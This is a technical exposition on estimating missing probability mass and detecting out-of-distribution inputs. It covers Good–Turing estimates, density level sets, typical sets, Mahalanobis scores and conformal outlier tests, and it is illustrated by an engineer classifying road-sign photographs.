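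The curse of dimensionality also affects the choice of r. Suppose 1,000 points are drawn uniformly from a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, with opposite faces joined so that edges have no effect. The expected missing mass is then (1 − 2.55r¹⁰)^1,000, where 2.55r¹⁰ is the volume of a ball of radius r.

| Distance r | Expected missing mass |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 98% |
| 0.40 | 77% |
| 0.45 | 42% |
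| 0.50 | 8% |

Two random points in this cube are typically about 0.9 apart. When the balls cover 92% of the probability, r is more than half that distance. In one dimension, an r of 0.002 would leave only 2% uncovered.

The engineer therefore has to trade coverage against closeness. If r is small, a photograph within r of the sample is nearly identical to one she has, but most valid photographs count as missed. A large r leaves few valid photographs missed, but a photograph of a cow might then be within r of one of a stop sign. She can use Good–Turing to estimate the coverage at each r, which is also one minus the false-alarm rate of a detector that rejects everything farther than r from the sample, but not to determine whether r is small enough that photographs within r of each other are meaningfully similar.

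If she wants to compare several values of r before choosing one, she needs a guarantee that covers all of them at once. Maurer's variance bound implies that the error for any one value is at most 1/n + √(3/(nδ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. To be 95% confident about twenty values together, she can set δ to 0.05/20. Even with 100,000 photographs, the error bound is then about 11 percentage points.

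Maurer offers another estimator for such cases. It goes through the last m sample points in order and calculates the share that lie farther than r from all earlier points. With m = 10,000, there is at most a 5% chance that the true missing mass exceeds this share by more than 3.5 percentage points at any of the twenty distances. This gives only an upper limit, and the share tends to be too high because each point is compared with only part of the sample. But an upper limit is often what the engineer needs, since underestimating the missing mass is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

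### Predicting the missing mass in advance

Before collecting any photographs, the engineer might ask how many she will need. Berend and Kontorovich answer this for a known number of kinds. A kind with probability p adds p(1 − p)^n to the expected missing mass after n photographs. This contribution is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is less than 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. Much more common kinds are almost always photographed, and a much rarer kind adds little even if it is missed. With m kinds, the expected missing mass is therefore at most m/(en), which is about 18% for 500 kinds and 1,000 photographs.

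If the number of kinds is unlimited, no such bound exists. Berend and Kontorovich prove that for any sequence of values falling to zero, however slowly, some distribution has a larger expected missing mass at every sample size. The engineer therefore cannot know in advance that 1,000 photographs, or a million, will be enough.

For distances, the corresponding bound uses a *covering number* N(r), the smallest number of balls of radius r needed to cover the space. If each ball of radius r/2 is treated as a kind, the expected missing mass at distance r is at most N(r/2)/(en), because a sample point in such a ball is within r of every other point in it. Berend and Kontorovich use balls of radius r instead and give the bound as N(r)/(en), but their argument does not support this bound because two points in the same ball of radius r can be up to 2r apart.

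The bound quickly becomes useless as the dimension grows. If the space is a cube with sides of length 1, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, then for r = 0.1 the balls of radius r/2 are cubes with sides of 0.1. Covering the space takes 100 of them in two dimensions, which limits the expected missing mass to 3.7% for 1,000 points. In three dimensions the limit is 37%. In ten dimensions the engineer would need 3.7 billion points before the bound fell below 100%. If the data lie close to a surface of low dimension, she only has to cover that surface, which can take far fewer balls.

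Maurer gives an example in which one sample is not enough to estimate how much samples of its size miss on average. Almost all the probability is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in a space with a very large number of dimensions, and a tiny amount sits at the sphere's centre. Random points on such a sphere are nearly always about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so if r is 1.2, a sample from the sphere alone covers almost nothing. But a sample that includes the centre covers everything, because the centre is at distance 1 from every point on the sphere.

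If the centre has a probability of about 0.07%, it appears in half of all samples of 1,000 points. The missing mass is zero in those samples and nearly 100% in the rest, so it averages about 50%. Good–Turing estimates the missing mass correctly in either case, because the sample points are all isolated when the centre is absent and all have a neighbour when it is present. The average is harder to estimate, because someone whose sample lacks the centre cannot tell this distribution from one where the centre has probability zero and the average is nearly 100%. Maurer proves that for every method of estimating the expected missing mass, some distribution of this sort leads to a root-mean-square error of almost 0.25 or more.

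The example also shows why the covering bound needs the smaller balls. One ball of radius 1.2 around the centre covers the whole space, so N(r) is 1. With 1,000 points, the uncorrected bound would then put the expected missing mass below 0.04%.

The engineer can predict what another set of 1,000 photographs would miss, rather than only assess the set she has, if no single photograph can cover too many isolated ones. Maurer measures this by the largest number of sample points that are all more than r apart yet fit inside one ball of radius r. This number is at most two on a line and five in a plane, but in the sphere example it can equal the sample size n. When it is small compared with n, the missing mass varies little from one sample to the next, so an estimate from one sample is informative about others.

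### Events that the sample selects

The same sample that determines which inputs count as missed must also be used to estimate their probability. The same problem arises when estimating a classifier's error rate from its training sample, because that sample determines the classifier and therefore which inputs it gets wrong. In *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) study the general case, where a known rule selects a set of inputs based on the sample and the task is to estimate that set's probability without new data.

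Leaving out one point at a time works if the rule is stable, meaning that removing one sample point changes the selected set only slightly. Let γ be the expected probability of the inputs that enter or leave the set when one point is removed. Feldman and colleagues show that the mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate is at most 1/(2n) + 3γ. For the missing mass of separate kinds, γ is at most 1/n. The root-mean-square error is then at most √(3.5/n), or about 0.059 for 1,000 photographs, which improves on Maurer's 0.084.

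Their main application is a classifier that memorizes exceptions. It consists of a base classifier and a table of training examples with their correct labels. If an input is in the table, the classifier returns the stored label. Otherwise, it returns the base classifier's answer. Its training error is always zero, so training error can't be used to estimate its performance on new inputs. Its true error rate is the probability that a new input is absent from the sample and the base classifier gets it wrong.

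Feldman and colleagues estimate this by counting the training examples that appear exactly once and that the base classifier mislabels, then dividing by n. Suppose the classifier treats photographs of the same kind as identical, and the base classifier mislabels 12 of the 40 kinds that appear only once. The estimated error rate is then 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This method requires training the base classifier only once, compared with 1,000 times for the full leave-one-out method.

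The estimate is reliable if the base classifier comes from a sufficiently simple family. A simple family has a low *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For two labels and VC dimension d, the mean squared error is of order d·log(n/d)/n, so d must be much smaller than n. Feldman and colleagues prove a second guarantee for cases where the base classifier's errors reveal little about which examples were in the sample.

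Without such a condition, the method can fail badly. In one construction, the base classifier often errs on exactly the inputs that appear once in the sample. The table corrects all of these errors, so the combined classifier is perfect, but its estimated error rate is about 37%. This happens even though the base classifier's training error accurately estimates its true error.

For some rules, no estimation method works. Suppose the engineer has ten photographs and records 1,025 yes-or-no features of each. She picks the feature that is present most often, taking the first in her list if there is a tie, and wants to estimate its true frequency. One feature is always present, and the others are independent coin flips. There is more than a one-in-four chance that exactly one of the coin-flip features is also present in all ten photographs. When this happens, the feature she picks is equally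 likely to have a true frequency of 100% or 50%, and nothing in the sample distinguishes the two cases. Feldman and colleagues extend this construction to any sample size n, with 2^n + 1 features, and show that every method has a mean squared error of at least 1/64.

Even for such awkward rules, estimating one probability can take much less data than learning the whole distribution. *Data-Dependent Probability Estimation via Sample Amplification* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) considers a list of d possible inputs. Learning the distribution well enough to answer every question takes on the order of d observations. If the rule is known in advance, about √d are enough for a fixed mean squared error, up to logarithmic factors. For a million possible inputs, that means thousands of observations instead of millions, before constants. The saving applies to average error. If the engineer needs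 large mistakes to be very unlikely, she may again need on the order of d observations.

### Inputs close to rarely seen ones

The engineer might also want to know how often her classifier will have to rely on a single example. The Good–Turing estimate for the total probability of kinds seen exactly k times is (k + 1)F_(k+1)/n. With fifteen kinds seen twice, the forty kinds seen once have an estimated total probability of 2 × 15/1,000 = 3%. They make up 4% of the sample, which on average slightly overstates their probability because it counts only the rare kinds that happened to appear.

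Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, extends this to inputs that merely resemble a kind seen k times, such as a sign with slightly different damage. The engineer decides in advance which kinds count as neighbours, then sets aside each photograph in turn and compares it with the rest. The estimate is the share of photographs that fall in the neighbourhood of a kind that appears exactly k times among the rest.

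Overlapping neighbourhoods make this harder to analyse than the missing mass. When a kind goes from k appearances to k + 1, its neighbourhood drops out of the selected set, except where the neighbourhood of another kind seen k times covers it. One photograph can therefore remove a large region or add one. Feldman and colleagues bounded the mean squared error by a term of order (k + log n)/n and asked whether the logarithm was necessary. Yi proves that it is not, with a bound of 53k/(2n). The key step is that the regions covered by the neighbourhood of only one kind seen k times cannot overlap, so their probabilities sum to at most 1.

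For k = 1, Yi's most precise bound limits the root-mean-square error to about 15 percentage points with 1,000 photographs and 1.5 with 100,000. A 15-point bound is too loose to be useful for probabilities of a few percent, although the actual error may be much smaller. The result also requires neighbourhoods that do not depend on the sample. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to estimate the error of a classifier that also uses each memorized exception to correct nearby inputs, because the sample then also determines which region is corrected.

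### Unseen facts in language models

Researchers use the same estimate to study false statements by language models. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, treat the training text as a sample of facts and consider arbitrary ones that a model cannot infer from a rule, such as what somebody had for lunch. They prove that a calibrated model, whose probabilities match the frequencies in real text, must generate false statements of this type at a rate close to or above the share of facts that appear exactly once. The result requires false statements to far outnumber true ones, and it does not cover arithmetic or frequently repeated facts. Further training can also lower the rate but make the model less calibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports experiments in which shifting probability towards well-learned facts reduced false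 statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that even an uncalibrated model will almost certainly make some false statements if it makes statements absent from its training data, assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, apply Good–Turing to a model's answers instead of its training data. They ask the model the same question several times and use the answers that appear only once to estimate the chance that the correct one has yet to appear.

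### How much, but not which

The engineer can thus estimate the total probability of what she has missed even when she cannot estimate the density. But the total does not identify the missing inputs. Two regions might have identical roads except that 4% of signs are half buried in snow in one and 4% are covered in graffiti in the other. If neither kind of sign appears in her sample, the sample is equally likely to have come from either region, and any estimate based on it will be the same for both.

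Distance does not solve this problem, because a photograph farther than r from the whole sample may show either a valid sign of an unseen kind or something invalid, such as a cow. Suppose that 4% of valid photographs and all invalid ones lie farther than r from the sample. If 1% of the images from the camera are invalid, about 80% of the distant ones are valid. If 20% are invalid, only about 14% of the distant ones are valid. The engineer cannot estimate the share of invalid images from her sample, because she collected only photographs of signs. To decide whether a particular photograph is valid, she needs a criterion that applies to single inputs.

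## First position: an input is in-distribution where the estimated density is high

The detector can use density as this criterion, accepting a new photograph if the estimated density there exceeds a threshold and rejecting it otherwise. Statisticians call the accepted region a *level set*. The underlying idea, in the words of Steinwart, Hush and Scovel's *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2005), is that anomalies are "not concentrated".

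In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) was concerned that industrial users could not show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He wrote that inputs that differ significantly from the training data are an important source of errors, and he tested a measure of novelty on a system that monitors the flow in oil pipelines.

### Why a level set is the best region

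Many regions hold 95% of the probability, but none is smaller than the level set that does. Let L be that level set, where the density exceeds t, and let G be another region that holds at least 95%. G must include enough points outside L to make up for the probability of any part of L it leaves out. Those added points have a density of at most t, while the omitted points have a density above t, so G adds at least as much volume as it leaves out. On the standard bell curve, the level set runs from −1.96 to 1.96 and has length 3.92. An interval that cuts off 1% on the left and 4% on the right also holds 95%, but has length 4.08.

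The smallest region with a given probability is a *minimum-volume set*. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) credits the concept to Einmahl and Mason (1992) and Polonik (1997). *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (2025) describes it as an extension of quantiles to several dimensions. For a bell curve in many dimensions, the set is an ellipsoid, and for two well-separated clusters, it can consist of two pieces. In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (2006), Scott and Nowak prefer to specify the region's probability instead of the density threshold, because the right threshold depends on the units of measurement.

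A small region is desirable because it accepts few invalid inputs. If invalid inputs are spread evenly over a bounded space, the fraction that the detector wrongly accepts equals the accepted region's share of the total volume. The level set minimizes that share.

The *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, a basic result about statistical tests, leads to the same conclusion. If valid inputs have density p and outside inputs have density q, the best test rejects inputs where the ratio q(x)/p(x) is highest, in the sense that no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more outside inputs. If q is a constant c, the ratio is c/p(x), which is high exactly where p is low. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace this argument to Bishop. They add that density then also gives the best possible AUROC, the probability that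 a detector ranks a random outside input as more foreign than a random valid one.

The argument depends heavily on outsiders being evenly spread. Images spread evenly over all possible pixel values look like static, which road cameras rarely encounter. Decorative boards, which they do encounter, cluster around the same pixel values as real signs. Järve and colleagues show that density gives the best ranking only if q/p depends on p alone. If a decorative board and a rare valid sign have the same density under p, but outsiders are much more common near the board, the best test would treat the two differently, which a density threshold cannot do.

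Steinwart and colleagues therefore make the choice of outsiders explicit. They measure density relative to a *reference distribution*, which the user picks, and note that many popular methods implicitly pick the uniform one. This turns the search for a level set into an ordinary classification task:

1. Mix real inputs and artificial ones drawn from the reference distribution in the proportion 1 to ρ.
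2. At a point where the relative density is h, the probability that an input is real is then h/(h + ρ).
3. This exceeds one half exactly when h exceeds ρ, so the best classifier for telling real from artificial inputs accepts the level set at threshold ρ.

The classifier's test error can also be used to compare detectors without examples of true anomalies. But the comparison is only as relevant as the reference distribution. If the contrast examples all lie in one corner of the space, as in the earlier example on the line from −10 to 10, nothing determines how the classifier labels inputs elsewhere.

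### The procedure

In practice, the engineer would proceed as follows:

1. Set some photographs aside and estimate the density from the others.
2. Calculate the estimated density at each held-out photograph.
3. Choose a false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and place the threshold so that 5% of the held-out photographs fall below it.
4. Reject every new photograph whose estimated density is below the threshold.

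The held-out photographs are necessary because each photograph used for the estimate raises the estimated density at its own location. A threshold based on those inflated values would be too high, so the detector would reject more valid photographs than intended. With 1,000 held-out photographs, the false-alarm rate will typically be within about 0.7 percentage points of the intended 5%.

This holds even if the density estimate is poor, because the threshold adapts to the scores the estimate produces. A detector that assigned random scores would also reject 5% of valid photographs. The quality of the estimate determines which valid photographs the detector rejects and how many out-of-distribution inputs it accepts.

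Other methods look for the region directly. Tax and Duin (2001) enclose the data in the smallest possible sphere, but let it leave out some training examples if this shrinks the sphere enough. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) look for a simple region where the probability that a new draw falls outside it is at most a preset value. They describe the region with a function built from kernels at a potentially small number of training points.

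Scott and Nowak give guarantees for methods of this kind. From a list of N candidate regions, their procedure picks the smallest one that contains at least a fraction α − φ of the n sample points. Here α is the desired probability, and φ = √((ln N + ln(2/δ))/(2n)) is a tolerance for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen region has a true probability of at least α − 2φ and is no larger than the smallest candidate whose true probability is at least α.

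Suppose the engineer considers all 5,050 brightness intervals with endpoints at multiples of 0.01 between 0 and 1. For α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, 1,000 photographs guarantee her a region with at least 79% of the probability, and 100,000 guarantee at least 93%. The guarantee does not require a smooth density, but it only compares the chosen region with others on the list. If valid signs form two clusters, an interval that covers both must also include the gap between them.

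### Two clusters and a gap

A density estimate can find separate clusters but may still assign positive density to the gap between them. Suppose night photographs make up 10% of the true distribution, with brightness spread evenly between 0.20 and 0.45, and daylight photographs make up the other 90%, spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.90. The true density is 0.4 in the night cluster, 2.25 in the daylight cluster, and zero elsewhere, including the gap, so applying any positive threshold below 0.4 to it would accept both clusters and reject everything else.

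The engineer estimates the density at x as the share of her photographs with brightness within 0.05 of x, divided by the width of this window, 0.1. At the centre of the gap, the window extends 0.025 into each cluster. A photograph falls in this window with probability 0.025 × 0.4 + 0.025 × 2.25, or about 0.066, so the average estimate is 0.66. This is higher than the estimate of 0.4 in the middle of the night cluster, so any threshold low enough to include ordinary night photographs also includes the centre of the gap.

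If we ignore chance variation, a false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at 0.25. The detector then accepts about 95% of the gap. It also rejects valid photographs at both edges of the night cluster, where part of the window is empty. All the false alarms come from these edges, so the detector rejects one night photograph in ten and no daylight photographs.

Narrowing the window to a tenth of its width solves most of the first problem, because the estimate is now zero from 0.455 to 0.495. But with 1,000 photographs, a window inside the night cluster contains only four on average, and some windows contain one or none. If the engineer requires at least two photographs in the window, the false-alarm rate is again about 1%, and the detector again rejects about one night photograph in ten. This time the rejected photographs are scattered through the cluster, wherever her sample is sparse.

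Better estimates would not prevent every rejection of this kind, because a level set excludes the inputs with the lowest density first. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, even the true level set would exclude all night photographs, since the smallest region with 90% of the probability is the daylight cluster. The kinds missing from the engineer's original sample have an estimated total probability of 4%, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate could reject all of them and still meet its specification.

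### How precisely the boundary can be found

On the bell curve, a large error in the estimate moved the boundary only a little, because the density drops steeply there. More generally, if an estimate is off by at most ε everywhere, it can put a point on the wrong side of the threshold only if the point's true density is within ε of it.

Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, describe how steep the density is near the threshold with an exponent a. The volume of the band where the density is within ε of the threshold is at most a constant times ε^a. If the density crosses the threshold with a nonzero slope, a is 1. If the threshold equals the density at the bottom of a smooth valley, the density nearby differs from the threshold by roughly the square of the distance from the bottom, so the band's width grows with √ε and a is 1/2.

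For a kernel estimate with a suitable bandwidth and a slightly adjusted threshold, Rigollet and Vert prove that the volume on which the estimated and true level sets disagree is of order

(n/ln n)^(−ab/(2b+d)),

where b is the smoothness near the threshold and d is the dimension. They also prove that no method has a better worst-case rate when ab is at most 1. The table shows how much more data it takes to halve this error for b = 1, which roughly means that the density changes at a limited rate. It ignores the logarithm.

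| How the density meets the threshold | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| At a definite slope (a = 1) | 8 times | 4,096 times |
| At the bottom of a smooth valley (a = 1/2) | 64 times | about 17 million times |

These figures count every misclassified point equally. Rigollet and Vert also consider a milder measure, which weights each misclassified point by how far its true density is from the threshold. For a = 1, halving this weighted error takes about 3 times as much data in one dimension and 64 times as much in ten. The weighted error falls faster because most misclassified points have densities almost exactly at the threshold, where accepting and rejecting are about equally justified, so they add little to the error.

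The theorem partly answers the objection that a density estimate has to be accurate at each point. Where the density is far from the threshold, the estimate only has to be on the correct side, and Rigollet and Vert show that a much rougher density there does not slow the rate of convergence. The objection still holds if the density is flat at the threshold. In their example, the density is 1/2 between 0 and 1 and lower elsewhere. With a threshold of 1/2, an arbitrarily small error can switch the entire interval from rejected to accepted.

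### Accepting everything that can occur

Some versions of this position set the threshold to zero, so the whole support, meaning every input with positive density, is in-distribution. This avoids excluding rare inputs, so a snow-covered stop sign is in-distribution just as a clean one is.

The drawback is that the sample provides the least information about the edge of the support. Suppose that valid inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the engineer takes the largest of her 1,000 observations as the upper edge. If the density is uniform, this estimate falls short of 1 by about 0.001 on average. If the density declines in a straight line to zero at 1, the average shortfall is about 0.028. If the density is proportional to the ninth power of the distance to 1, the average shortfall is about 0.48, so the sample provides almost no information about the upper half of the support.

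The engineer could extend the region by drawing balls of radius r around the sample points, as in the previous section. Good–Turing then estimates how much valid probability remains outside the balls, but not how far the support extends. If the true distribution is a bell curve, accepting the whole support excludes nothing. Platt and colleagues, whose paper's title refers to estimating the support, still allow a preset share of valid inputs to fall outside the estimated region.

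### Typical sets

Another variant rejects some points because their density is too high. Suppose an input consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a standard bell curve. The density is highest at the centre, where all the numbers are zero. But the squared distance from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Nearly all draws therefore lie about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the centre. The chance of a draw within 25 of the centre is less than one in 10^20.

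The density of a 1,000-dimensional standard normal distribution is about 10^217 times higher at the centre than at a typical draw, but there is far more volume farther out. The level set with 95% of the probability is a ball of radius 32.8 around the centre. A detector that accepts every input in this ball would accept an input of 1,000 zeros, although no real sample would contain anything like it.

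Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose to accept only the *typical set*, the region where nearly all draws fall. Their test works as follows:

1. Calculate −ln p̂(x) for the training data and take the average, which estimates the entropy of the distribution.
2. Repeatedly draw groups of held-out inputs, calculate the average of −ln p̂(x) for each group, and record how far it lies from the training average.
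3. Set a limit that most of these groups stay within.
4. Reject a new group if its average differs from the training average by more than the limit, in either direction.

A group can be a single input. In the example with 1,000 numbers, a single-input test with a 5% false-alarm rate accepts distances between about 30.2 and 33.0, so it rejects the centre. Larger groups make the test more sensitive, since averaging 25 inputs cuts the random variation to a fifth. However, the engineer then learns only that something is wrong with a batch of photographs, not which ones to reject.

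Level sets are still optimal against outsiders spread evenly over a large region. Such outsiders would almost never land near the centre, because the volume there is negligible, so a detector loses practically nothing by accepting inputs near the centre. The typical set is an improvement only if real outsiders are concentrated in such places. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that this explains why some models assign higher densities to foreign images than to their own training data, and their test detected the foreign datasets in several of these cases.

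One objection is that a distribution has many typical sets. Consider an input whose first number is 31.6 and whose other 999 numbers are zero. It passes the test because its distance from the centre is typical, although it looks nothing like a real draw. A different test could require that between 43% and 57% of the numbers be positive. The region that test accepts also holds more than 99.99% of the probability, but it excludes this input. No input would pass every such test, because for any input there is a region that excludes it and still holds all the probability. Somebody therefore has to decide which properties matter, because the distribution alone does not determine them.

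*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) also challenges the typical-set explanation and attributes the high densities of foreign images to errors in the estimate.

### From pixels to learned features

Many detectors now estimate density from a classifier's *features* instead of from pixels. Features are the numbers the classifier calculates just before it assigns a label. ResNet-18, a small standard network, produces 512 of them, far fewer than the number of pixel values in most photographs. Training also pushes the features to reflect what distinguishes the labels, whereas pixel densities depend heavily on low-level properties of an image. Density thresholds had an early success with feature vectors of only 16 dimensions, and *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) suggests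 that they may have worked because the dimension was so low.

The best-known example is the *Mahalanobis score*, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced for neural classifiers. They describe each class by a bell curve in feature space. Each class c has its own mean μ_c, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score of an input x with features f(x) is

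M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

M(x) is minus the squared distance from x to the nearest class mean, with each direction scaled by its usual variation. For example, if two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first feature and 16 in the second. The logarithm of the nearest class's Gaussian density at x is half of M(x) plus a constant. The constant is the same for all classes because they share the covariance matrix Σ, so a threshold on M(x) is a threshold on the density of the nearest class.

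Lee and colleagues assume a bell curve, which avoids the slow convergence of kernel estimates. Their method still needs a fair amount of data because a covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries, and the engineer has only 1,000 photographs.

They justify the assumption by noting that bell curves with a shared covariance give label probabilities of the same form that a standard network computes. This makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it, because other feature distributions also give that form. Gao, He and colleagues (2025) found in *TSRE* that many features have clearly skewed distributions. Their method applies typicality to each feature separately. It determines the feature's usual range, shifts that range to account for the skew, and clips any value outside it before scoring the input.

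Lee and colleagues tested their score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using pictures of house numbers as outsiders. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the basic score caught 55% of the outsiders, compared with 32% for the network's own confidence. Combining several layers of the network and slightly altering each input raised this to 96%. However, they tuned these additions on 1,000 of the house-number pictures, so the improvement is partly due to knowing the outsiders in advance. They also proposed tuning on deliberately manipulated training images instead.

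Järve and colleagues tested a more flexible density estimate by training a diffusion model on the features of a ResNet-18 and using the model's density as the score. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and similar photographs as the out-of-distribution data, it reached an AUROC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.69 for a single bell curve and 0.60 for a kernel estimate. A simple score based on the distance to nearby training examples did better, at 0.91. On a dataset with 200 classes, the diffusion model fell to 0.52, below the single bell curve's 0.71, possibly because the model was too small or its training too short. Density is evidently still hard to estimate well after moving to features.

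The Mahalanobis score is also highest for an input exactly at the class mean, even though valid inputs are rarely close to the mean in high dimensions. If a class follows a Gaussian distribution in 512 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a valid input from the class mean is typically about 512.

When the density is estimated over features, the level set becomes the best test against outsiders spread evenly over feature space, but nobody knows whether cows and decorative boards are spread that way. Since a network is trained only to separate the training labels, its features may omit whatever distinguishes a decorative board from a direction sign. The two would then have nearly the same features, and even a perfect estimate of the feature density would give them nearly the same score.

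## Second position: being in-distribution is a fact about how an input was drawn

On the second position, a distribution describes a source, here the process that puts listed road signs in front of the engineer's cameras, and an input is in-distribution if it came from that source. A decorative board and a direction sign can get the same density score but have different origins, since a road authority put up the sign and perhaps a shopkeeper put up the board. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) states the detection task in terms of origin, as testing whether a single input comes from the true distribution P or from some other distribution Q. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) likewise defines outliers as observations that do not come from P.

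If one of the cars photographs the stop sign half buried in snow, the photograph comes from the right source, so rejecting it would be a false alarm. A density threshold would accept a picture of a clean stop sign that a colleague added from a manufacturer's catalogue, but that picture is out-of-distribution because no car took it.

One argument for this position is that error rates are averages over everything the source produces. In the earlier example, the classifier had an overall error of 2%, and about half of the errors came from rare signs. If the engineer declared those signs out-of-distribution, her "in-distribution" error would fall to about 1%, but the cars would encounter the signs as often as before.

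The drawback is that the image alone may not reveal its source. If a share π of incoming images comes from Q, the probability that an image x came from P is

(1 − π)p(x) / ((1 − π)p(x) + πq(x)),

where p and q are the two densities. Suppose 10% of the images come from catalogues, and clean stop signs are five times as common there as on the road. Then only 64% of the clean stop signs that reach the classifier come from the road, and two of them may match pixel for pixel. A timestamp or a file name might identify the source, but a score based on the pixels cannot.

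### The conformal test

The engineer rarely knows Q, so she cannot calculate this probability. But she can limit how often she rejects photographs from P, using a method called *conformal prediction*. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, describes an efficient version, which works as follows for detecting outliers:

1. Use the training photographs to build a score that measures how strange an input is. A low estimated density would do, as would the distance to the nearest training photograph.
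2. Score n other photographs from the same source, the *calibration set*.
3. Score the new photograph and count the calibration photographs that are at least as strange.
4. Calculate p = (1 + this count)/(n + 1).
5. Reject the new photograph if p is at most α, the chosen false-alarm rate.

The proof assumes only that the calibration photographs and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability is the same in every order. The new photograph's position therefore doesn't distinguish it from the others. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are always exchangeable.

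If the photographs are exchangeable, so are their n + 1 scores, because the engineer fixed the scoring rule beforehand. Without ties, the new photograph is equally likely to hold any rank from strangest to least strange. The p-value is at most k/(n + 1) exactly when the new photograph is among the k strangest, which has probability k/(n + 1). The false-alarm rate is therefore at most α. Ties can only make p larger and false alarms rarer.

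This argument holds for any score, any distribution and any number of dimensions. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) also describes a variant that needs no separate calibration set. The score may depend on all n + 1 inputs, for example through their average, as long as it treats them symmetrically. But the engineer must then recalculate every score for each new photograph.

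Suppose she has 999 calibration photographs. At α = 0.05, she rejects a new photograph if at most 49 of them are at least as strange. A photograph of a cow gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/1,000, but so does any road sign slightly stranger than all 999. If she wants at most one false alarm in 10,000, she needs at least 9,999 calibration photographs, because with fewer the test could never reject anything.

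The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets she might have collected. With her actual set, the rate depends on where the 50th-strangest score happened to fall. Bates and colleagues, drawing on Vovk's work, give the exact distribution of this realized rate for continuous scores and independent draws. It is a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. Here ℓ is 50, so the mean is 5% and the standard deviation is

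√(0.05 × 0.95/1,001) ≈ 0.0069,

which gives the 0.7 percentage points mentioned earlier. About 95% of calibration sets lead to a rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. At a 1% threshold, the standard deviation is 0.3 points, almost a third of the intended rate.

An engineer who has only one calibration set may want a stronger guarantee. Bates and colleagues raise the p-values so that, for at least 90% of calibration sets, the false-alarm rate stays within its limit at every threshold. With 1,000 calibration points, their simplest adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and 0.001 to about 0.005. This guarantee requires the draws to be independent, not just exchangeable.

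### How many outsiders the test catches

The guarantee covers only inputs from P. With random scores, the test would flag just 5% of inputs from other sources. It can flag more only if the score reflects a difference between those sources and P.

If outsiders are rare, most rejected inputs may be valid, as in the earlier example of photographs far from the sample. Bates and colleagues therefore also consider the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of valid inputs among those rejected. To keep this rate at or below α, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and rejects the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure controls the rate even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

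Guan and Tibshirani use conformal tests to classify inputs and detect outliers at the same time. Their method, BCOPS, tests for each label whether the input could have come from that class, and returns every label it cannot reject. If it rejects them all, it returns an empty set and so abstains. For an input from any known class, the set includes the correct label with probability at least 1 − α.

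To get a useful score, they train a program to distinguish a class's training examples from unlabelled incoming inputs. An input looks strange for that class if inputs like it are much more common among the incoming inputs than in the class.

They compared BCOPS with two alternatives in a simulation with two classes, ten features and a required coverage of 95%. The outsiders differed from the first class in only one feature, which didn't help tell the two classes apart.

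| Score | Outsiders refused | Known inputs given only the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Class against incoming inputs (BCOPS) | 84% | 95% |
| Density of the class | 46% | 57% |
| Class against the other known class | 20% | 94% |

When Guan and Tibshirani trained the methods on handwritten digits from 0 to 5 and tested them on all ten, BCOPS was also the best at rejecting the unfamiliar digits. However, it needs a collection of incoming inputs that contains outsiders, so whether it rejects a given photograph can depend on the other inputs in the collection. This dependence makes sense because the other inputs are evidence about which sources are active, though it would be odd if being in-distribution were a matter of appearance.

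### Why the guarantee cannot hold for every input

Like a density threshold, a conformal test can reject all signs of a rare type while keeping its overall false-alarm rate. Vovk gives the example of a method that errs for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both groups could object to calling this a 5% error rate.

If the engineer chooses the categories in advance, she can fix this by comparing each new photograph only with calibration photographs in the same category. Vovk proves that the false-alarm rate then holds within every category. But she needs enough calibration photographs in each. With 40 of signs in snow, the smallest possible p-value for a new photograph in that category is 1/41, or about 0.024. With fewer than 19, the test can never reject a photograph at the 5% level. With only one, the p-value is either 0.5 or 1.

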